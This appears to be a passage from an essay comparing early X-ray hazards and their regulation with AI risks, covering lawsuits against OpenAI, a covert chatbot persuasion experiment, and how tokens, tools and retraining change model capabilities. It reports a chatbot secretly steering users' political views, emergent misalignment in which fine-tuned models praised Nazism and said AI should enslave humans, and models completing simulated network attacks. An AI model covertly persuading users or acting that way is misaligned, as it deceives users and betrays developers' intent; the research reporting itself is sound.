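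These are allegations rather than findings, and OpenAI defends its record. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, though "no system can be perfect". It wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

OpenAI also offers some evidence about ordinary use. According to its figures, reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

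An average is a poor guide to the people most at risk. If one teenager in a hundred spent five hours a day with the chatbot, that group would add only three minutes to the daily average (0.01 × 300 = 3). A survey of typical X-ray patients in 1896 would have been just as reassuring, because serious injuries occurred mostly among people who used the tube constantly.

The Galway trial that Derham describes depended on whether ordinary care had been taken, and the profession had no agreed standard for that. The states suing OpenAI rely partly on a different claim, that it deceived consumers. A court can examine that claim by comparing what the company told the public with what it knew, even if the industry has no agreed standard for a safe chatbot.

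The court in Galway had to rely on Haire's word for how long he had exposed the boy's knee to X-rays, whereas a court today may be able to read everything a chatbot wrote to a user. Deciding whether those words caused what the user did next will still be hard. An X-ray burn appears on the part of the body nearest the tube, but a person in distress usually has other troubles that could also explain their actions.

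The lawsuits partly support the reassuring account, because people have noticed alleged harms and institutions are responding. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, before the eight states sued, and Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may concern earlier incidents. But the week before the suits, the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of the new protections did not work as intended. If the allegations are true, the protections also came too late for people who had already been hurt.

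Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are seeking court orders to change ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages, and that some want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. This restriction is the kind of precaution that Kapoor and Narayanan think should need strong justification. The same lawsuits also allege harm that has already happened.

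### Covert persuasion

People have also feared that whoever controls a popular chatbot could use it to change millions of users' political views without their noticing. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Experiments seemed to confirm that chatbots could be persuasive enough to change political views. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found seven models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Scientific American ran an article headlined *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

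In most such experiments, however, researchers pay people to discuss a political question with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service with web search and other common features, and had participants use it for four weeks so that they would come to trust it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

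- **Covert persuasion.** The chatbot argued against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could bring the subject up naturally.
- **No persuasion.** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **One open conversation.** People used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

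The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, and because it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money.

| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
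| 95% interval for that change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Median length of the passages about basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The one-point change could easily be due to chance. The attitude scale, which combines three questions, gives better evidence that covert persuasion had some effect, though a very small one. The interval also includes changes of more than three points, which could decide a close election.

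Part of the explanation is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it do so, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version of the service. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If all the effect came through those conversations, the average effect on people who had one because of their group was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations, which is still about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

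The chatbot could not have pushed harder without putting users off. Even with such restrained instructions, people in the covert group were more likely to say it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that wanted to influence its users could still do more than the researchers did, for instance by training a model to be persuasive instead of only changing its instructions. The participants also knew they were in a study. An effect that takes years to build up would not appear in eight weeks, though the weekly surveys showed no clear sign of one growing.

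This experiment is the best recent evidence for the reassuring account, because researchers measured a feared harm directly and found it small. Experts' fears of inherited radiation damage also proved exaggerated, but showing this took forty years, while the experiment took a few months. The experiment also shows why a dangerous ability may do little damage in ordinary use. Chatbots can be very persuasive, just as an X-ray tube can burn a hand, but the harm depends on how often and for how long people are exposed.

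Researchers could not use the same design to test the harms alleged in the lawsuits, because it would be unethical to assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions. Kienböck could use rats to find out what was causing X-ray burns, but no animal can replace a person talking to a chatbot. OpenAI could get closer to an answer by giving each new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users first and comparing the two halves. It would need to find out what happened to those users after they closed the chat, and the public would learn the result only if the company published it.

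## What the physics of the tube fixed about the hazard

Kienböck's rat experiments in Vienna were useful to doctors in Boston and Galway because the same physical laws governed all their tubes. One could therefore object to the X-ray precedent because physics fixed what a cathode-ray tube did, whereas an AI model's capabilities can change. This is broadly right about X-rays, but a tube's hazard could grow faster and less predictably than "fixed" implies.

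### Voltage, distance and shielding

An X-ray beam consists of photons, each carrying a small packet of energy. A photon from a tube gets its energy from a single electron and cannot carry away more than that electron had. The electron got its energy from the voltage across the tube, so the highest photon energy is

E = e × V

where e is the electron's charge and V is the voltage. Physicists usually measure such energies in electronvolts, the energy an electron gains from one volt. A tube running at 50 kilovolts therefore produces photons of at most 50 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and most of them have less. Since more energetic photons generally penetrate further, the voltage also limits how penetrating the rays can be.

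The beam weakens with distance because the rays spread out. At twice the distance from a small source they cover four times the area, so the intensity falls with the square of the distance. Röntgen reported in his first paper that the brightness of his screen roughly followed this rule.

A shield weakens the beam by absorbing the same fraction of it in each successive layer. The thickness that halves the intensity is the half-value layer, h. If all the photons have the same energy, a shield of thickness x leaves

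I = I₀ × (1/2)^(x/h)

of an original intensity I₀. Suppose an operator moves from one metre away to two and puts three half-value layers in between. The distance leaves 1/4 of the intensity and the shield leaves 1/8 of that, so the operator receives 1/32 as much as before.

This calculation assumes that the source is small, that the air absorbs nothing and that no rays scatter off the walls. It also assumes that all photons have the same energy, although a real tube produces a range of energies. Suppose half of a beam's intensity comes from soft rays, of which a sheet of metal lets through 10 per cent, and half from harder rays, of which it lets through 90 per cent. One sheet halves the beam. Three sheets leave about 36 per cent, rather than the 12.5 per cent expected from halving it three times, because hard rays make up 90 per cent of the intensity that remains after the first sheet. An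 operator who relied on the simple formula would receive almost three times the expected dose.

The radiation that escapes from a shielded tube rises steeply with voltage. For a given current, the X-ray energy produced inside the tube rises with roughly the square of the voltage, so going from 25 to 30 kilovolts adds about 44 per cent. But the tube's glass stops most of the weaker photons, and a higher voltage produces more of the photons that can get through. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, or NCRP (1968), warned that the same five-kilovolt rise in a television picture tube may increase the exposure outside it 10 to 20 times.

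Klystrons, tubes that amplify microwaves for radar and particle accelerators, show a similar effect. Richard Lehman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported measurements on one in *Electronic Product Radiation and the Health Physicist* (1970), the Bureau of Radiological Health's proceedings of a US symposium. When he raised the voltage from 139 to 176 kilovolts, about 27 per cent, the X-rays leaking past the klystron's shield became 13 times as intense.

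Lehman also found a klystron that seemed to break the rule about photon energy. Its power supply gave 120 kilovolts, but when the tube was amplifying microwaves, the average photon energy was well over 120 keV. He concluded that the microwave fields inside the tube were accelerating some electrons further. The rule still held for the electrons' actual energy, but anyone who estimated that energy from the supply voltage would have underestimated how penetrating the X-rays were.

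These relations made safety measurements reusable. A physicist who had measured one tube could estimate the output of a similar one at the same voltage and current, and work out how much lead to put around it. Dose limits also still applied when the machines changed, because they referred to the energy tissue absorbed, whatever the source, so Gerrit Kemerink could judge an 1896 machine by a modern threshold.

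### Tubes that changed in use

Operators of early tubes could not freely set the voltage and current. A Crookes tube needs a little gas, because charged gas atoms strike the cathode and knock out the electrons that form the beam. The tube's glass and metal parts absorbed some of this gas during use, so the tube needed a higher voltage to keep working and gave off more penetrating rays. Two tubes of the same design could therefore behave quite differently, and so could one tube on different days.

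The best measurements of this come from classrooms. In 1970 American science teachers were still demonstrating cathode rays with tubes much like those that physicists used before 1895. John Villforth, the director of the Bureau of Radiological Health, told the symposium that nobody had tried to redesign them to avoid unnecessary exposure. His colleague William Properzio tested three classroom tubes that were meant to produce X-rays, running each from a small and a large induction coil:

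| Tube | Coil | Estimated voltage (kilovolts) | Current (milliamperes) | Exposure at 30 cm (roentgens an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | 65 | 0.03 | 9.7 |
| 1 | Large | 75 | 0.15 | 53.9 |
| 2 | Small | 50 | 0.18 | 72.0 |
| 2 | Large | 73 | 0.20 | 208.0 |
| 3 | Small | 65 | 0.10 | 13.2 |
| 3 | Large | 85 | 0.15 | 94.4 |

On the small coil, tube 2 ran at the lowest voltage but gave more than five times the exposure of either of the other two tubes. Its higher current explains part of this. The rest may come from differences in the target or the glass, or from errors in the voltages, which Properzio estimated from the length of a spark. Using the same type of tube and the same coil was therefore not enough to reproduce an exposure.

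Some tubes not meant to produce X-rays were more troublesome. Properzio tested a new tube designed to show that cathode rays can heat foil until it glows. Connected correctly, it ran at about 15 kilovolts and he detected no X-rays. When he reversed the connections, the voltage rose to about 55 kilovolts and the tube produced X-rays. After a few minutes he connected it correctly again, but it stayed at about 55 kilovolts and kept producing X-rays, because running it backwards had removed gas from inside. At first he could restore the tube by heating it to release the gas back into it, but with continued use the change became permanent. A teacher who reversed the connections by mistake could have had the same result.

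Another tube, which used a magnet to bend the cathode rays, changed in the opposite direction. Within minutes it dropped from 50 kilovolts and about one roentgen an hour to about 15 kilovolts and less than a thousandth of that exposure rate.

Properzio concluded that nobody could predict whether one of these demonstration tubes would give off X-rays, even if it was working properly and an identical tube gave off none. In a 1969 survey of 181 secondary schools, inspectors measured 64 tubes of the kind that casts the shadow of a metal cross on the glass, and 77 per cent emitted X-rays. The highest reading was 5 roentgens an hour at 30 centimetres, 500 times the limit that the Bureau of Radiological Health then proposed for classroom tubes.

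The same physics applied in all of these tests, but the tubes ran at different voltages and currents. A teacher could in principle have measured these, but had no obvious reason to check when the demonstration was working.

### Coolidge's tube and the First World War

In 1913 the American physicist William Coolidge eliminated most of this variation by removing nearly all the gas. His tube got its electrons from a hot tungsten filament instead. The filament's temperature controlled the current and the power supply controlled the voltage, so an operator could set each separately and get nearly the same output the next day.

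Coolidge's new tube made the hazard easier to measure, but it could also carry larger currents for longer. Since X-ray output rises in proportion to current, the tube could deliver a harmful dose faster than most gas tubes.

Kemerink and colleagues point to poor training, primitive conditions and the wartime use of fluoroscopy to explain the small rise in future victims among people who began X-ray work around the First World War. They do not connect the rise with the stronger tube. In fluoroscopy, the operator watches a live image on a glowing screen. Armies often preferred it to photography because it avoided the cost of film and the wait for processing. But a fluoroscope has to stay on while somebody looks at the image, and that person is close to the beam.

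Even the rise in individual risk is uncertain. The war brought in many new operators, so there would have been more victims with no change in the risk to each.

### What the formulas left out

The formulas describe the rays until tissue absorbs them, but not the injury that follows. A dose of 2 Gy reddens skin but warms it by only about one two-thousandth of a degree, so a physicist who judged the danger by the amount of energy would have expected no injury.

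Only studies of people and animals could reveal the injuries X-rays caused. Anyone with the right instrument could check whether a worker had exceeded the 1934 dose limit, but no calculation about the tube could show whether that limit was low enough to prevent leukaemia.

### The television sets of 1967

By the 1960s engineers understood how tubes produce X-rays, and doctors knew that X-rays cause cancer. General Electric still sold about 90,000 colour television sets that it later recalled because they could leak too much radiation.

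Televisions of that period formed their pictures with a cathode-ray tube, which fired electrons at a phosphor-coated screen. Black-and-white sets used 10 to 12 kilovolts and colour sets 25 to 30, according to Bradley's *Genesis of Radiation Control Legislation for Electronic Products*. The difference mattered because the glass normally stops nearly all the X-rays produced below about 20 kilovolts.

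The NCRP had prepared for this change. In 1959 it recommended that no home television emit more than 0.5 milliroentgens an hour at any readily accessible point five centimetres from its surface. It set the limit low because even a tiny dose might matter if most of the population received it, and it mentioned future sets with higher voltages. But the main source of X-rays in 1959 was the front of the picture tube, which gave off a broad, fairly even beam.

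Colour sets also contained a shunt regulator, a smaller tube that kept the high voltage steady by drawing off spare current. Its electrons crossed about the same voltage as those in the picture tube and struck metal, so it worked as a small X-ray tube. Hayashi, Kitao and colleagues (1964), in *X-rays from Color Television Receivers*, measured Japanese components and found that the regulator leaked X-rays strongly and needed more careful shielding than the picture tube, though simple shielding would be enough.

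Two years later GE began making its 1967 models with a redesigned chassis. *What You Should Know About X-Ray Radiation in TV Sets* (1967), in the trade magazine Radio-Electronics, explains that the company had set the regulator tube in a well with no external shield underneath. A beam about the size of a fingernail escaped downwards through the tube's socket. GE's engineers found the leak in routine retests, after customers had bought many of the sets.

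The size of the beam helps explain how they missed it. Instruments of the time typically averaged the radiation over about 100 square centimetres, so a beam covering only one square centimetre would register at a hundredth of its true intensity unless the user corrected for the beam's size. The instruments were also slow, and a thorough check of a large set took much of an hour. Someone who expected X-rays mainly from the front of the set would have had little reason to spend that time searching underneath it.

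Congressional records confirm the figure of 90,000 sets and show how uncertain officials were about the danger. Tran's history of the resulting law, *The Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act of 1968* (2006), reports that GE told the National Center for Radiological Health about the problem in January 1967 and recalled the sets in May. On 18 May the centre said it had no evidence that any television had exposed viewers to excessive radiation. Five days later Representative Paul Rogers told the House that the Public Health Service thought the radiation could reach 600 times the safe level. The centre's director later acknowledged that people could receive too much radiation if they sat close to a set, or if the set stood high enough for the downward beam to reach them.

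If "safe level" meant the NCRP's limit, 600 times that was 300 milliroentgens an hour, or roughly 0.003 Gy an hour. At that rate, the same patch of skin would have had to stay in the beam for about 700 hours to receive 2 Gy. Burns were therefore very unlikely, and the concern was about cancer and inherited damage from small doses. *Television Radiation*, an advice page from the US Food and Drug Administration, says there is no evidence that radiation from televisions has injured anyone.

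Sets from companies other than GE also leaked X-rays. Manufacturers tested more than 500 colour sets after the recall and found none above the limit under normal operating conditions, but surveys in people's homes gave much worse results. A health department physicist in Suffolk County, New York, went door to door testing about 5,000 sets from 37 manufacturers. About 20 per cent exceeded the limit, including at least one of every brand, according to Radio-Electronics' *TV X-Rays Are Back* (1969).

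A Canadian survey posted X-ray film to volunteers, who taped it to their television sets for at least 20 hours of viewing. Of the 459 sets, 11 per cent exceeded the radiation limit. The share was 19 per cent for sets bought in 1966 or earlier and 4 per cent for those bought in 1969. The strongest radiation was most often at the bottom of the set.

One likely reason for the difference is that sets in homes sometimes ran at higher voltages than their makers intended. Radio-Electronics warned repairers that many sets designed for 25 or 26 kilovolts could run at up to 33, and that emission rises roughly with the square of the voltage. That rule describes the X-rays produced inside a tube, so a repairer who used it to estimate the leakage outside would have greatly underestimated the effect of raising the voltage.

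Before the recall, the federal government could not compel manufacturers to meet the limit or test their sets. The US Congress passed the *Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act of 1968* to protect the public from radiation from electronic products. President Johnson signed it on 18 October 1968, and the government issued the first standard under it, for televisions, on 25 December 1969.

The standard kept the 1959 figure of 0.5 milliroentgens an hour but made the test much harder to pass. Leonard Horn of Underwriters' Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, described the three stages to the 1970 symposium:

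- **From January 1970,** testers had to run a set at its maximum rated supply voltage and turn the viewer's controls to whatever positions produced the most X-rays.
- **From June 1970,** they had to do the same with the controls that only a repairer could reach.
- **From June 1971,** they also had to reproduce whichever component or circuit failure produced the most X-rays.

Two officials from the Bureau of Radiological Health argued that this would protect the public better than lowering the limit without changing the test. The home surveys support their argument, because the industry had reported full compliance with the same limit under normal conditions.

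### How far the hazard could change

The tube's hazard could grow, but physics restricted the ways in which it could do so. A reversed connection turned a harmless demonstration into a source of X-rays, and a redesigned chassis let a beam out through the bottom of a television. The dose depended on the energy and number of the electrons, the target they struck, the shielding, the distance and the length of exposure. People could measure or control all of these, although they often failed to.

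That restriction made the television test possible. A set has only a few controls that affect its X-rays and a limited number of parts that can fail, so testers could look for the worst combination. They also knew they were looking for X-rays. Any that escaped would darken the film, so the Canadian volunteers did not need to know which component was leaking or why.

The same restriction made it possible to correct a limit that turned out to be too high. When doctors learned that smaller doses could cause cancer, committees could recommend a lower limit in the same units, and physicists could use existing measurements to work out which machines needed more shielding.

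## Why an AI system's capabilities are not fixed when it is built

Nobody can work out most of what matters about an AI system from a short list of settings, as a physicist could for an X-ray tube's beam from the tube's voltage, current and shielding. An AI system consists of chips that do the arithmetic, a set of weights that the chips work on, and whatever prompts, tools and computing time a user adds. People can change any of these without changing the others, and each change can alter what the system can do.

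### Computing power and capability

Chips are the closest AI equivalent of a tube's glass and electrodes, but they reveal little about the hazard. The same chips can run a translation model or a model that writes exploits, depending on which weights somebody loads. An inspector who examined only the hardware could learn how large a model it can hold and how fast the model would run, but not what the model can do.

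The computing power used in training looks like a more promising counterpart to voltage, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have recently contributed more than computing power. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Outsiders had generally guessed a higher number.

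Kaplan was answering Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit would work rather like a cap on a tube's voltage.

A cap on voltage limits how penetrating a tube's rays can be, but loss does not limit a model in that way. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models:

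| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan attributes most of the difference in capability to reinforcement learning after pretraining, and finds the same pattern in Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140.

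Anthropic used its own index and tested the models under differing conditions. The models o1 and o3 also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so some of their lead comes from computing time during use rather than from training. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, since any agreed limit would bind it. Still, a gap of 22 points between models with the same loss is hard to explain by test conditions alone.

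Pretraining loss can also improve faster than capability. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to Radar Digital, measures of capability did not speed up to match, and researchers have not agreed on why.

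### More time with the same weights

A user can get more from a model without changing its weights by letting it work for longer. Models read and write text in tokens, each about the length of a short word, and testers usually set a token budget for each attempt. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised the budget for security tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The length of task that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of a human expert's work to 14.

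That is a sevenfold increase, or about 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated in February 2026 that this length doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that rate, a tester could get as much improvement by changing one setting as new models would have brought in about 13 months (2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13).

No model completed the 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens, it would have reported that no model could take over the network.

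*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI produced with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. An attempt at the 50-million limit was still inexpensive, costing about $10 on average and never more than $60. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so going from 25 million tokens to 50 million helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million.

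McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked whether this holds outside security. They gave six models five attempts at each task under each of two sets of conditions, with summaries of earlier work so that the models could continue past their normal memory limit. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. The average gain over the usual budget varied a great deal:

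| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
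| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests already had generous budgets, which may be why a larger one added so little. HealthBench didn't have a generous budget, so its result suggests that extra time doesn't help much with that kind of medical question.

The scoring also favored the models. On most of the tests, a task counted as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model then replaced it with a wrong one. In half of the attempts, the testing program also gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. A person who asks a model an open question has no such program to check the answers, but an attacker has something close to it because it is usually obvious when an exploit fails.

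An AI model given more tokens may complete a task it had never completed before. Running an X-ray tube for longer also makes it more dangerous, but the dose is proportional to the exposure time, so an operator could measure the dose from a short session and calculate the dose from a long one. For AI models, AISI is still trying to develop ways to predict the results of expensive tests from cheap ones.

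### Prompts and tools

The idea that people can improve a finished model cheaply is older than these tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, showing it solved examples, or generating many answers and choosing the best. To compare them, they asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well with the technique as an unaided model trained with C′, then

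compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Toolformer was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. Tool use therefore improved Toolformer's results by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computing power would have, and teaching it to use the tools took about a thousandth of the computing power of its original training. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, with no extra training, improved results on one set of language tests by as much as a more than 26-fold increase would have.

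Most of the techniques in the survey gave a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. One per cent of that is $500,000, and some techniques cost less than a hundredth of one per cent, or $5,000. Many more people can afford these amounts than can afford to train a leading model.

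Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one kind of problem may not carry over to others. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models, so the techniques would probably add less today.

Tools still make a difference in recent tests. ExploitBench is the set of 41 browser flaws on which Mythos Preview did so well. Cheng and colleagues report that no other model gained full control through any of these flaws in the standard set-up. The only other model to do so succeeded with two flaws, and only when it used a proprietary scaffold, which is a program that organises a model's work and connects it to tools.

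### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Further training changes the weights themselves, and can do so without changing the model's name. AISI, for example, tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The first never finished the second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. It also finished the 32-step network six times, compared with three for the first.

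Ten attempts are too few to reliably distinguish three successes from six. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of a difference, and so is Epoch AI's comparison across many security tests. Epoch AI found that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 and that the later one was ahead of GPT-5.5 by about four months of ordinary progress, though the uncertainty in that gap is wide.

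The checkpoints also responded differently to extra time. AISI reported that the first was still improving on the 32-step network when it reached the 100-million-token limit, whereas McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer one levelled off before then, at a high score. A government that had read only AISI's first report would have relied on measurements of a weaker model with the same name. AISI concluded that large jumps in capability can occur without a new release.

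### Narrow training with broad effects

Retraining can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the training never touched. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first described a case in February 2025 and examined it further in Nature in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that contained only code with a security flaw, without any warning or comment.

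The model learned to write flawed code, which it produced for more than 80 per cent of new programming requests. It also began to answer ordinary questions by praising Nazi ideology, giving dangerous advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had not expected these answers. They call the effect emergent misalignment, and a misaligned model is one that acts against what its developers and users want.

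To measure it, they asked eight questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o grade the answers for harm and coherence. The retrained model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50 per cent after the same training, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

Betley and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing the training examples:

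- **Secure code.** A model trained on similar requests with safe replies did not become misaligned.
- **Harmful requests.** A model trained to stop refusing harmful requests obeyed them, but did not volunteer harmful answers to ordinary questions in the same way.
- **Flawed code on request.** A model trained on the same flawed code, but with users who asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security, did not become broadly misaligned.

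The last comparison is the most informative because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues infer that the results differed because of the apparent intent behind the replies, since secretly inserting a flaw into somebody's program is malicious and supplying one for a lesson is not.

Training on numbers had a similar effect. The researchers asked a model to continue sequences of numbers while instructing it to be evil, then left that instruction out of the training data. The sequences contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on them, most noticeably when the test questions had the same format as the training examples.

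Other groups have found the effect in many models. Betley and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. One proposed explanation is that a model represents many kinds of bad behaviour in a shared way, so strengthening one strengthens the others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that separately trained models shift in nearly the same internal direction.

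The effect has limits. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They trained models on harmful answers from one combination and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring would be more likely to tutor badly in finance than to write bad medical summaries.

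The damage was also easy to undo. When Askin and colleagues trained the misaligned models on good answers from almost any of the twelve combinations, the rate of misaligned answers fell nearly to zero. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the damage may be harder to undo in larger ones.

Betley and colleagues say that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Most studies of the effect use training examples written by other models. When Wang and colleagues used wrong answers written by people, the resulting models were misaligned but often also incoherent. When they mixed good code with insecure code, the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure.

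Emergent misalignment is a change in behaviour rather than capability, because GPT-4o could already write flawed code or hateful sentences before it was retrained. It matters here because a change in one area can create a hazard in another. The classroom tube that kept giving off X-rays after somebody reversed its connections is only a partial parallel. Film near the tube would have revealed the X-rays, but retesting the retrained model only on programming would have found the flawed code and missed the other harmful behaviour.

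### What a test result means

A capability test therefore gives a different kind of information from a reading of a tube's output. Suppose s(w, e) is how often a model with weights w succeeds at a task under elicitation e, meaning a particular combination of prompts, tools and computing time. What the model can do at its best is the highest value of s over every possible e. Testers can try only some of them, so, apart from chance variation,

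highest success rate found in testing ≤ highest success rate possible

The test gives a lower bound on what the model can do. Success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed with different prompts, different tools or more tokens. Further training changes the model's weights, so even the lower bound may no longer hold.

A television also has settings, but few enough that testers could look for the worst combination. Nobody can list every prompt and tool that people might use with an AI model, and some important ones may not exist until after the test.

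The bound applies only to the task as tested, and AISI tested on networks without defenders. Leaked answers can also inflate a score. The same test can therefore understate what a model can do in the laboratory and overstate what it would do outside.

Low success rates also need careful reading. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. At $10 an attempt, a model that succeeds one time in twenty costs $200 per success. A criminal who needs to break in only once might willingly pay that, even though a company would not rely on a tool that fails 95 per cent of the time.

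Even estimates of the pace of progress depend on the token budget. For models released in the year before its study, AISI found that the trend in security tasks was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. AISI now recommends that testers report how a score changes with the budget instead of a single number.

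Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", with developers introducing protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Radiation committees could use the dose in tissue to decide how far below a harmful level to set their limit, but an AI developer has to guess how much other people will improve the model later. AISI's sevenfold difference from tokens alone suggests that a small buffer would not be enough for hacking.

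### The limits that remain

The argument has limits, because some models fail at a task however much help they get. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on AISI's 32-step network well short of the end, even with up to 100 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off at smaller budgets than the newer ones. All six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget. According to AISI, extra computing time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit.

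Computing power also limits what developers can achieve with better algorithms. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A developer with few chips could know about the design but gain little from it. Kaplan emphasizes algorithms but still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

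Skills tend to improve together, so a developer whose model has become much better at programming has good reason to test it again for hacking. AISI has also found, across 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly with the time a person takes, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

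This is a little like the formulas for an X-ray tube, and testers can use it to choose a sensible budget. But unlike the formula for photon energy, it has exceptions. AISI says that individual tasks vary widely around it, and newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks. AISI also fitted it to models from a few years, and says it may change as models become more efficient.

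### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Tube makers could not stop fast electrons from producing X-rays, but an AI developer can try to keep a dangerous capability from forming by removing the relevant material from the training data.

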